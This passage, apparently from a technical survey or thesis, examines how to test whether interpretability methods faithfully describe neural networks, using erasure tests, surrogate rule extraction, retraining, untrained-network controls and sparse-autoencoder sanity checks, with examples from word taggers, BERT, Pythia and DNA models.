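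Retraining fixes the mismatch, but it tests a new network instead of the one being explained. Suppose a tagger recognises *-ing* forms by the final `g` alone. If that `g` is erased from all the words and the tagger is retrained, the new tagger can use `in` instead and stay just as accurate, although the original depended on `g`. The blanks can also reveal the label. If an explanation always highlights two letters in *-ed* forms and three in *-ing* forms, the new tagger can tell the forms apart by counting the blanks. Steady accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't show that the original model ignored the erased letters.

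A large fall in accuracy doesn't show that an explanation describes the model either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps from several methods without using the model or the images. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one kind of filter and in 76 with another. ROAR seems to give better scores to explanations that highlight connected areas. On bird photographs, a retrained network was 71.0% accurate after a random half of the pixels was erased, but only 28.2% accurate when the erased half was a single random rectangle. A subword is a connected run of letters, so the equivalent baseline for words is a rule that always erases the last two or three letters. An extracted list should do better than this rule before anyone treats it as a description of the model.

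Another option is to prepare the model in advance. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa on inputs with masked tokens, so that masking no longer produces unfamiliar inputs. This did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, and a single training run is enough for any number of erasure tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of altering the input and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Such training would take little compute for a character model with 10,000 training words. If it is done before deployment, the tested model is the same one that people use.

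Other researchers instead erase each token partially, setting a share of the numbers in its vector to zero in proportion to its importance score (*Gender Bias in Explainability*, 2025). The problem is that methods that assign higher scores remove more of the input. An explanation that gives every token a score of 0.9 removes about nine tenths of the input, whether or not it ranks the tokens correctly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores for how much information each method is expected to remove.

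### Checking the measures against known answers

Erasure scores from different models are not directly comparable either. Suppose one tagger labels a word as past if it finds either of two cues, while another requires both. In a word with both cues, erasing one changes only the second tagger's output. If the score averages the change after erasing one cue and the change after erasing both, a perfect explanation scores 0.5 for the first tagger and 1 for the second. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that a model's inner workings set such upper and lower limits on its scores, and argues that this undermines conclusions from many influential studies. It proposes rescaling each score by the limits for that model, which takes a lot of computation.

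The measures also give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another, and recommends reporting several measures and where they conflict. To find out which measure is right, researchers need cases where they already know what the model uses.

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested existing faithfulness measures on perfect explanations, taken from decision trees whose reasoning can be read exactly. In two experiments with image datasets, every measure indicated a lack of faithfulness, and even the best deviated by 30% from the correct value. They conclude that these measures are not reliable enough for real use.

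Later studies construct the known answer in other ways:

| Study | Material | Source of the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| *F-Fidelity* | Several types of data | Explanations made worse in controlled steps |
| *XAI-Units* | Synthetic data | Networks with hand-set weights |
| *A Causal Lens* | Explanations in plain language | Language models with edited knowledge |
| *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* | Tables of data | Data in which each feature's importance is known |

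*F-Fidelity* (2024) tests whether a measure ranks worsened explanations correctly, and its own measure does so more consistently than earlier ones. *XAI-Units* (2025) sets the network's weights by hand because a trained network might solve a synthetic task in an unplanned way, which would make the supposed ground truth wrong. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) counts how often a measure scores the faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one, and argues that new measures should have to pass this test first. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) cites a review that found more than 400 evaluation measures. It also notes that comparisons of different subsets have consistently found many popular measures unreliable.

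None of this work covers letters within words, so it doesn't show how well comprehensiveness would work on a tagger. An analyst can check this by planting a character, as Godin and colleagues did, and running the erasure test on it before relying on the test for real endings.

### Swapping endings and inventing words

Replacing an ending with another real ending avoids most of the problems caused by erasing it. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that random deletions could change an image classifier's answer even when most of the image remained recognisable, so it fills the gaps with plausible content instead. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, uses a language model to rewrite one detail of a question at a time, then measures how much each detail affects another model's answers. The test revealed cases where a model's stated reasons hid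 the influence of social bias.

Substitution can also separate subwords that overlap. `ban` and `kba` share two letters in *ablakban*, so erasing one damages the other. Changing the stem's final `k` to `p` gives the invented form *ablapban*, which still contains `ban` but not `kba`. If the model still identifies the "in" case, `kba` isn't necessary for identifying it in this word.

With the right choice of words, substitution can even test whether the model follows a rule. Suppose that a tagger has `ed$` on its pattern list and that its training words include *limped*, *limping* and *embed*. Four words then distinguish four accounts of how it works. *Flimped*, *flimping* and *gembed* are invented:

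| Word | Suffix rule only | Memorised words only | Rule with memorised exceptions | Similarity to stored words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *flimped* | past | default label | past | past |
| *flimping* | present participle | default label | present participle | present participle |
| *embed* | past | base form | base form | base form |
| *gembed* | past | default label | past | base form |

*Flimped* and *flimping* have the same stem, so any difference between their labels must come from the ending. A tagger that had only memorised words would give both the same default label. *Embed* shows whether the tagger applies the rule without exceptions. *Gembed* ends in `ed` but closely resembles *embed*, so its label helps show whether the tagger uses a rule or similarity to stored words. Either would give *flimped* the same label, because it resembles *limped*.

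One set of words is weak evidence, because the tagger may be responding to something incidental in the spelling of *gembed*. An analyst would need dozens of sets with different stems, and should avoid letter combinations that are rare in English. A language model's tokenizer may also keep *walked* as one token but split *flimped* into three, so the two inputs differ in more than their stems.

This test evaluates the whole tagger. To check what the `ed$` pattern contributes, the analyst can repeat the test with the pattern's score set to zero. If *flimped* loses its past label while *flimping* keeps its label, the pattern contributes to the past-tense rule specifically. If nothing changes, some other part of the model can produce the label without the pattern.

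### Building a surrogate from the patterns

Even if every pattern in a list matters, the list may leave out most of what the model does. To test the list as a whole, the analyst turns the patterns into a simple classifier, called a surrogate, and counts how often it gives the same output as the model.

- agreement = inputs with the same output from both / all inputs

The surrogate's predictions have to be compared with the model's outputs, not with the correct labels. If the model wrongly labels *embed* as past, a surrogate that makes the same mistake describes the model better than one that labels the word correctly. The model's mistakes are the most informative cases, because two classifiers can agree on easy inputs by both being right. Agreement also needs a baseline, because always choosing the most common label can be right for most words, as in Godin and colleagues' Finnish data.

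Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, built one of the earliest surrogates of this kind. They turned an LSTM that classifies reviews into a ranked list of phrases:

1. For each word, calculate the factor by which the LSTM's update at that word multiplies the unnormalised score of each label.
2. Collect runs of words in which every factor exceeds 1.1 for one of the labels.
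3. For each phrase, multiply the factors of its words, average the products over all its occurrences, and divide the average for "positive" by the average for "negative". A ratio far above 1 marks a positive phrase, and one far below 1 a negative phrase.
4. To classify a new text, go down the list from the strongest phrase and return the label of the first one that occurs in it.

They compared three ways of scoring words. The most elaborate takes into account how much of a word's contribution the LSTM discards later in the text. A simpler version ignores this, and the last uses gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's vector. The table gives accuracies in per cent on Yelp reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and WikiMovies, a set of questions about films. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies and shows how often the LSTM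 and the rules from the elaborate scores could agree:

| Task | LSTM | Rules, elaborate scores | Rules, simpler scores | Rules, gradients | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 | 81.8–91.2 |
| Sentiment Treebank | 87.3 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 | 63.5–88.9 |
| WikiMovies | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 | 54.4–94.2 |

The ranges are wide because two classifiers' accuracies only loosely limit how often they agree. Murdoch and Szlam write that their rules approximate the WikiMovies LSTM with less than 6% error. That figure is the difference between two accuracies, but the rules and the LSTM could give different answers to as many as 45.6% of the questions. On the Sentiment Treebank, two classifiers with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 70% of the sentences. A Naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and has no access to the LSTM,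 is 82.6% accurate there, better than any of the extracted rules. Only the agreement rates could show whether the rules resemble the LSTM more than Naive Bayes does.

The rules fail when context overrides a phrase. The LSTM correctly labels the review "it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental" as negative, but the rules stop at *gets the job done* and return "positive". *Witty dialogue* and *happy ending* cause similar mistakes. These patterns are sensible, and the LSTM may well treat them as positive evidence, but the rules can't weigh them against the rest of the sentence.

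Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, built a recurrent network from regular expressions, which are hard patterns written by people. One expression labels any question that contains *how far*, *how long* or *distance* as "distance". They converted each expression into a finite-state automaton and stored its transitions as numbers, 1 for allowed and 0 for forbidden. Before training, the network behaves almost exactly like the expressions, and it can then learn from data. After training, they set every weight above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives regular expressions again.

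The three datasets contain questions about flights (ATIS), general questions sorted by the type of answer (QC) and text messages that may be spam (SMS). All values are accuracies in per cent:

| System | ATIS | QC | SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original expressions | 87.0 | 64.4 | 93.2 |
| Network before training | 86.5 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| Network after training | 96.5 | 91.3 | 98.8 |
| Expressions recovered from the trained network | 87.5 | 73.6 | 92.0 |

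Training raised accuracy on QC by about 29 points, but the recovered expressions are only 9 points better than the originals, and on SMS they are worse. The trained QC network and its recovered expressions differ in accuracy by 17.7 points, so they must disagree on at least 17.7% of inputs. The expressions therefore can't closely describe the network, even though Jiang and colleagues designed it to be convertible. Much of what the network learned must lie in the exact sizes of its weights, which rounding destroys.

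The recovered expressions are still useful for finding what the originals lacked. The one for questions about aircraft, for example, had gained *jet* and *737*. However, one of its transitions accepts any of 787 different words, so a person can hardly read the expression.

In *SoPa++*, the thesis that adapts SoPa for explainability, the network itself uses a threshold to round each pattern's score to 0 or 1 before the classifier uses it. A regular expression either matches or doesn't, so it can in principle reproduce everything that a pattern passes on. The accompanying code derives a surrogate from the trained network, runs both on the same texts and measures the distance between their outputs, a comparison missing from the two earlier studies. By default, the network has 50 patterns for each length from three to six. The code can also repeat the comparison with different numbers of patterns,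 thresholds and random seeds, which shows whether a close match was luck.

High agreement on new inputs, well above the baselines and including the model's mistakes, shows that the patterns contain enough information to predict the output, but not that the model calculates it in the same way. Agreement may also be lower on other kinds of input. Low agreement may mean that the list lacks suppressing patterns, that the rules combine the right patterns wrongly, or that the model uses information that no pattern of this kind can express. Examining the disagreements, as Murdoch and Szlam did, helps distinguish these causes.

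### Training again from different random starts

All the tests so far concern one trained model. If the aim is to learn something about a task or a language, the result should also hold for other models trained the same way. To check this, the analyst trains perhaps five models that differ only in their random starting values, repeats the extraction on each and compares the lists of patterns.

Separately trained models have no patterns in common, so the comparison has to use subwords or positions in words. If two top-ten lists share seven entries, their Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. Models with similar accuracy can produce different lists, as Godin and colleagues' two Spanish taggers did.

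*Towards Transparent AI* describes a similar test, in which low consistency between models with similar behaviour counts against an explanation method. This inference isn't safe. Two models may have learned to use different letters, and then a faithful method should produce different lists. Running the erasure test on every model can resolve this, as these invented results for five models show:

| Subword | Models with it in the top ten | Outputs that change after erasure |
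|---|---|---|
| `ing$` | 5 of 5 | 68–75% in all five |
| `at` | 5 of 5 | 0–1% in all five |
| `ked$` | 1 of 5 | 40% in that model, 2–4% in the others |

`at` is perfectly stable, probably because it is common, but none of the models relies on it. One model does depend on `ked$`, although it looks like noise when only the lists are compared. Only `ing$` supports a general statement about models trained for this task.

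Repeated training also provides the baseline that Ács and Kornai's similarity scores lack. With five copying models and five analysis models for one language, there are ten pairs of copying models, ten pairs of analysis models and 25 mixed pairs. In both of these invented cases, the mixed pairs have an average similarity of 0.60:

| Average similarity | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Two copying models | 0.84 | 0.63 |
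| Two analysis models | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One of each | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gap between same-task and mixed pairs | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Only case A shows a clear difference between the tasks. The gap is also easier to compare across languages than the raw similarity, because word length affects all three kinds of pair, so much of its effect cancels out.

Five models per task are enough for a simple significance test. Ten models can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If task made no difference, the split by task would have a 1 in 126 chance of producing the largest gap. With three models per task there are only ten splits, so even the clearest result would occur by chance one time in ten.

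All the pairs also have to use the same words, unlike in Ács and Kornai's comparison. Limiting the comparison to words that all ten models get right would ensure this but may leave mostly short, easy words. Reporting the gap both for these words and for the whole test set would show how much the selection affects it.

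## How a neat list can overstate what the model uses

A list of patterns can look neat because of the choice of texts, the extraction method or the network's design. It can also describe a surface cue instead of the concept in its label, or fit only the kinds of input used to build it. Studies of language models and DNA networks have documented all these errors, mostly through comparisons that an analyst of word patterns could repeat. Erasure, surrogates and retraining take work, and analysts have little reason to run them when a list already looks convincing.

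### One neuron, three descriptions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they kept the final-layer vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of a text. They treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron and, for each neuron, read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

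The top sentences for neuron 221 suggest a clear description in each collection, but no two of these descriptions agree. The top Quora questions are about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets begin with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, a character takes something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers:

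| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

A random direction looks as meaningful as a neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper behind this comparison gives no confidence intervals. The 95% Wilson intervals are 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top sentences and random ones is clear, but samples of this size could miss a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. Annotators also found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. The paper doesn't report how many neurons annotators saw in more than one collection, so this average may be based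 on only a few neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to the arrangement of BERT's vectors. Each collection occupies a region distinct enough that a simple classifier can usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences farthest out in any direction are often neighbours with something in common. Annotators also contribute to the effect, and the number of patterns they recorded per set ranged from 0.56 for the most cautious to 1.6 for the most eager.

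An analyst would notice the problem when the description changes on a new dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues advise choosing the test data carefully or confirming an explanation on several datasets. For Ács and Kornai's English models, which had only verbs as input, an analyst could check whether the pattern that matches `s$` in *walks* also matches it in *dogs*.

BERT may still have consistent directions despite this result. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of all neuron-token pairs, versus 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.6% of pairs showed a steady change in the same direction, which would practically never happen by chance. So most relationships found in one collection don't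 carry over to the others, but some do, and these are easier to see across the whole range of activations than in the top ten.

### Neat features from untrained networks

Testing on more data doesn't help if the method finds neat patterns in any network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

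- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that *dog* never has the same vector twice

A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it most. To score the description, a language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but the last version in the list scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

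The descriptions from random networks can sound sophisticated. One feature activates on the token `Stark` in *Starkville*, *Stark Raving Solutions* and *Tony Stark*, but the language model described it as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

Such features exist because a random network still processes the same token in the same way each time. Suppose that z lists the few properties present in an input, that the columns of D are their directions, and that W is a matrix of random weights:

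- input: x = Dz + noise
- output: Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The output combines the same few properties, but with different directions, so an autoencoder can find them there too. This derivation covers a single multiplication, but in small experiments with a complete random network, Heap and colleagues found signs that the nonlinear layers also preserve this structure or even strengthen it. The version with fresh random vectors has no such structure to preserve, which is consistent with its poor scores.

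The clearest warning sign is that nearly every neat description refers to a single token, even in late layers. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, where features with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions, such as one that activates on *Development* and *Authority* in texts about economic growth.

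Heap and colleagues raise a good objection to their own study. The token `Stark` is in the input, and information about it survives the random layers, so an autoencoder that finds it may be correctly describing a very simple computation. The result therefore counts against using description scores as evidence of learning, but Heap and colleagues do not claim that the features of trained models are artefacts.

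### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction stayed fixed at its random starting value. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. A third froze the encoder, which determines when each feature activates.

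According to the abstract, these versions match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of feature descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. But the figures for descriptions and editing come from the version whose directions could change, which is less random than it sounds. A vector can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so directions that can reach 0.6 could still learn a lot.

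With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and one type of autoencoder reproduced 58% of the variance in the model's vectors instead of 85%. Concept recognition was affected much less. At one setting, the fixed and fully trained versions both scored 0.70 using a single feature per concept. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The same applies, on a smaller scale, to choosing the best of 120 patterns for a grammatical tag.

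Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type recovered 43%. A feature list from any of the first three would show what is common in the data but almost nothing about the rest. The researchers present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of autoencoders themselves.

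Some methods pass a test with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's own dimensions for features, without an autoencoder. Of 175 features, it detected none in versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B with random weights, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, average detection scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the random models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. The random models still score above chance because similarities between token vectors survive random weights, as in Heap and colleagues' explanation.

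In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even with four unstable features removed for every stable one to compensate for their weaker activity.

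A feature that seems to detect a run of letters needs checking in a second autoencoder before anyone attributes it to the language model. A feature that doesn't reappear there may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features as a group cover much the same part of the vector space in every autoencoder, which suggests that each training run divides the same structure differently.

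### What an untrained control can rule out

The same control would take little compute for word models. In an invented example, a trained SoPa model matches `ed$` in 300 of 1,000 words and `at` in 60. Twenty untrained copies with different random weights match `ed$` in 20 to 95 words and `at` in 25 to 110. The trained model's count for `ed$` is well above the untrained range, so training must have increased it. Word frequencies and pattern lengths alone could explain its count for `at`.

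The model may still use `at`, because later layers can learn to use a detector that existed by chance before training. The comparison also doesn't show that `ed$` affects the output, because the untrained copies only provide evidence about how the matches arise. A control like this can show that a high count isn't evidence of learning, but not whether the model uses a particular pattern.

How to interpret a randomised control also depends on which parts are randomised. If the control keeps the trained letter vectors, it keeps any similarity the model has learned between `a` and `e`, so a difference between the trained model and this control must come from the patterns or later layers. If the control randomises the letter vectors as well, the difference could come from any part of the model.

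### Whole patterns or fragments

A network's design can determine whether a learned pattern appears whole in one detector or is split across several. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, studied this with DNA, which is convenient because it has only four letters. Certain proteins attach to DNA at short sequences called motifs. Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters, planted one to five motifs in each, and trained networks to report which of 12 proteins' motifs were present. They therefore knew which patterns a network should find.

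All their main networks had 30 filters of 19 letters in the first layer, followed by pooling. Unlike SoPa, which keeps one score per pattern for the whole input, these networks divide the sequence into windows and keep each filter's highest score in every window. Koo and Eddy varied the window size. Accuracy in the table is the probability that the network gives a sequence with a certain motif a higher score than one without it:

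| Pooling window | Accuracy | Filters that resemble any known motif | Filters that resemble a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 2 letters | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 letters | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 letters | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
| 25 letters | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 letters | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The first and fifth networks are equally accurate, but almost all the filters in one show complete motifs, while almost none in the other do. The difference comes from the window size. Suppose one filter detects GTG and another detects CAC. With windows of three letters, the second layer has enough information about their order to tell CACGTG from GTGCAC. With windows of 20 letters, it doesn't, so the first layer has to detect each motif as a whole.

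Further experiments support this explanation. In the network without pooling, 85% of the second-layer filters resemble a planted motif, so that layer does combine the fragments. In another network, Koo and Eddy kept the two-letter windows but reduced the second layer's filters from five positions to one, so that they could no longer combine neighbouring fragments. The share of first-layer filters that resemble a planted motif rose from 0.7% to 75%. A network with three-letter filters and 50-letter windows can't detect whole motifs in either layer, and its accuracy fell to 0.65.

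The last two columns also show that matches to a reference list can be misleading. With two-letter windows, about seven of the 30 filters resemble some motif in the database, but almost none resembles a motif that was planted in the data. A researcher who didn't know which motifs were planted might have reported seven discoveries. Two-letter subwords carry the same risk, because they are likely to match part of some suffix in a grammar.

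An analyst can test whether a list consists of fragments by changing the network's design and retraining it. If the entries change while accuracy stays the same, the original list reflected how the network split the computation between its layers. The list from SoPa Seq2seq may well consist of fragments, because the decoder can combine matches such as `ól$` with a consonant detected elsewhere. Retraining the model with only four- and five-state patterns, or without attention, would show whether longer endings appear.

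Koo and Eddy propose building networks that have to learn whole patterns. On real DNA data, 75% of the filters in the network with 25-letter pooling windows resembled a relevant motif, compared with 2% in the one without pooling, and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 0.903 compared with 0.918. Koo and Eddy caution that seeing what a filter detects doesn't show how important it is. The number of filters that detect a motif doesn't measure its importance either, since it can depend on how easily training finds the motif from a random start.

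### "Reasoning" features that respond to phrases

Even a complete pattern can have the wrong label. When Ma and colleagues inserted tokens such as *wait* into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features responded. They ran this test on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, each time with the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. Some examples show what "responded" means:

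| Model and type of reasoning text | Large rise | Medium | Small | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |

Ma and colleagues divided the rise in average activation by the typical spread of the values. They called a result of at least 0.8 large, at least 0.5 medium and at least 0.2 small. The range of 45% to 90% includes features with small rises. Features with large rises make up 23% to 66% of those in the main results.

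They then examined 248 features that had shown little or no rise. For each feature, the language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what it detects and wrote two kinds of text to test it. The first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and the second reworded a strongly activating text while keeping its reasoning. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to openers such as *Let's break down* or *I need to figure out*.

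This is strong evidence against calling these features "reasoning" on the basis of activation alone, but weaker evidence that no reasoning feature exists. A persistent search may find exceptions for almost any detector, so it would help to know how many well-understood features, such as one for French text, would hold up under the same search. The top 100 features initially selected may also have been poor candidates, because worked mathematics differs from general web text in topic and style as well as reasoning.

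Ma and colleagues also explain why an autoencoder might retain a cue better than reasoning. The penalty on activations shrinks each one by a fixed amount and removes any that are smaller than that amount. Suppose the amount is 0.2 and a text contains a cue and some reasoning, each with a total strength of 1. The cue always points in the same direction, so 0.8 of it remains, or 64% of its squared strength. The reasoning varies from text to text and spreads over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. Most of these values are below 0.2 and are removed, so only about 1% of the squared strength remains. This calculation assumes an ideal autoencoder, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

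The best defence of the model is that its reasoning may involve many features together, which a test of single features can't detect, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that detects a cue can also influence the output. When they strongly amplified one of the top features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. They describe the effects of amplification as minimal or harmful, and this effect was large. But amplification this strong may damage the model in ways unrelated to the feature's normal role.

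An analyst can check whether a feature responds to a concept or only to a spelling cue by testing words that have just one of the two. For a feature labelled "past tense", suitable words include *slept*, a past tense without -ed, and *embed*, which is not a past tense. If the feature activates on *embed* but not on *slept*, "ends in -ed" is the better label.

### Simplified models on new inputs

A correct label can still fail on unfamiliar material. To examine this problem, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as `([])[]`, with 20 types of brackets and up to ten levels of nesting (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). The models had to predict which closing bracket comes next, which requires finding the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.

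They then simplified the second attention layer in three ways. The first reduced the vectors that determine attention to a few dimensions. The second replaced each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar ones. The third kept the vectors unchanged but gave all the attention at each position to the highest-scoring earlier position. They measured how often each simplified version made the same prediction as the original model.

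The simplified model, with only four dimensions, agreed with the original on almost 100% of sequences whose nesting structure had occurred in training. On new structures, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles them.

The third simplification failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on new structures, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was about 75% accurate. The simple description would have hidden some of the original model's errors.

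The failures seem to come from details that familiar inputs don't require. The simplified vectors captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even level. This can be enough to tell level 3 from level 4, but not level 3 from level 5. When the original and simplified models chose the wrong bracket, they often attended to one exactly two levels too high or too low.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the models had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. By contrast, deeper nesting in Java made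 no visible difference, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket.

A surrogate built from subword patterns needs the same kind of test. If it agrees closely with the model on random test words but less so on longer words, rare stems or invented verbs, it describes the model only for familiar words. Building the surrogate from a wider range of words may reduce this gap, as Friedman and colleagues expect in some cases. But a method that keeps only the strongest signals can still miss a weak one that becomes decisive in unfamiliar words. A surrogate that fails on invented verbs may still be useful to a developer whose system will only process common ones.

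### When the model matches patterns by design

In a soft-pattern network, the analyst can directly see which letters a detector responded to, without relying on an autoencoder or a written description. This is an advantage over methods that infer a detector's meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly.

The advantage applies only to the match itself. An untrained SoPa network produces equally exact matches, including accidental ones in words where no pattern fits. A count of exact matches depends on which words are chosen, and the matched letters may be only part of the ending that the whole model detects. The list may also leave out evidence against a label, such as the stem of *gusta* or a suppressing token.

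An exact match also doesn't show how much the pattern affects the output. Suppose the layer after the patterns multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The match `ed` in *walked* scored 0.72 in the earlier worked example. With a weight of 5 for "past", it adds 3.6 to the score for that label. With a weight of 0.1, it adds only 0.072, which will rarely change the answer, yet the list of matches is the same.

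The analyst can read the weight directly in this simple classifier. In SoPa Seq2seq, information also reaches the decoder through attention, so the analyst would have to block both routes or change the letters in the word, then check whether the decoder still produces the past-tense tag.
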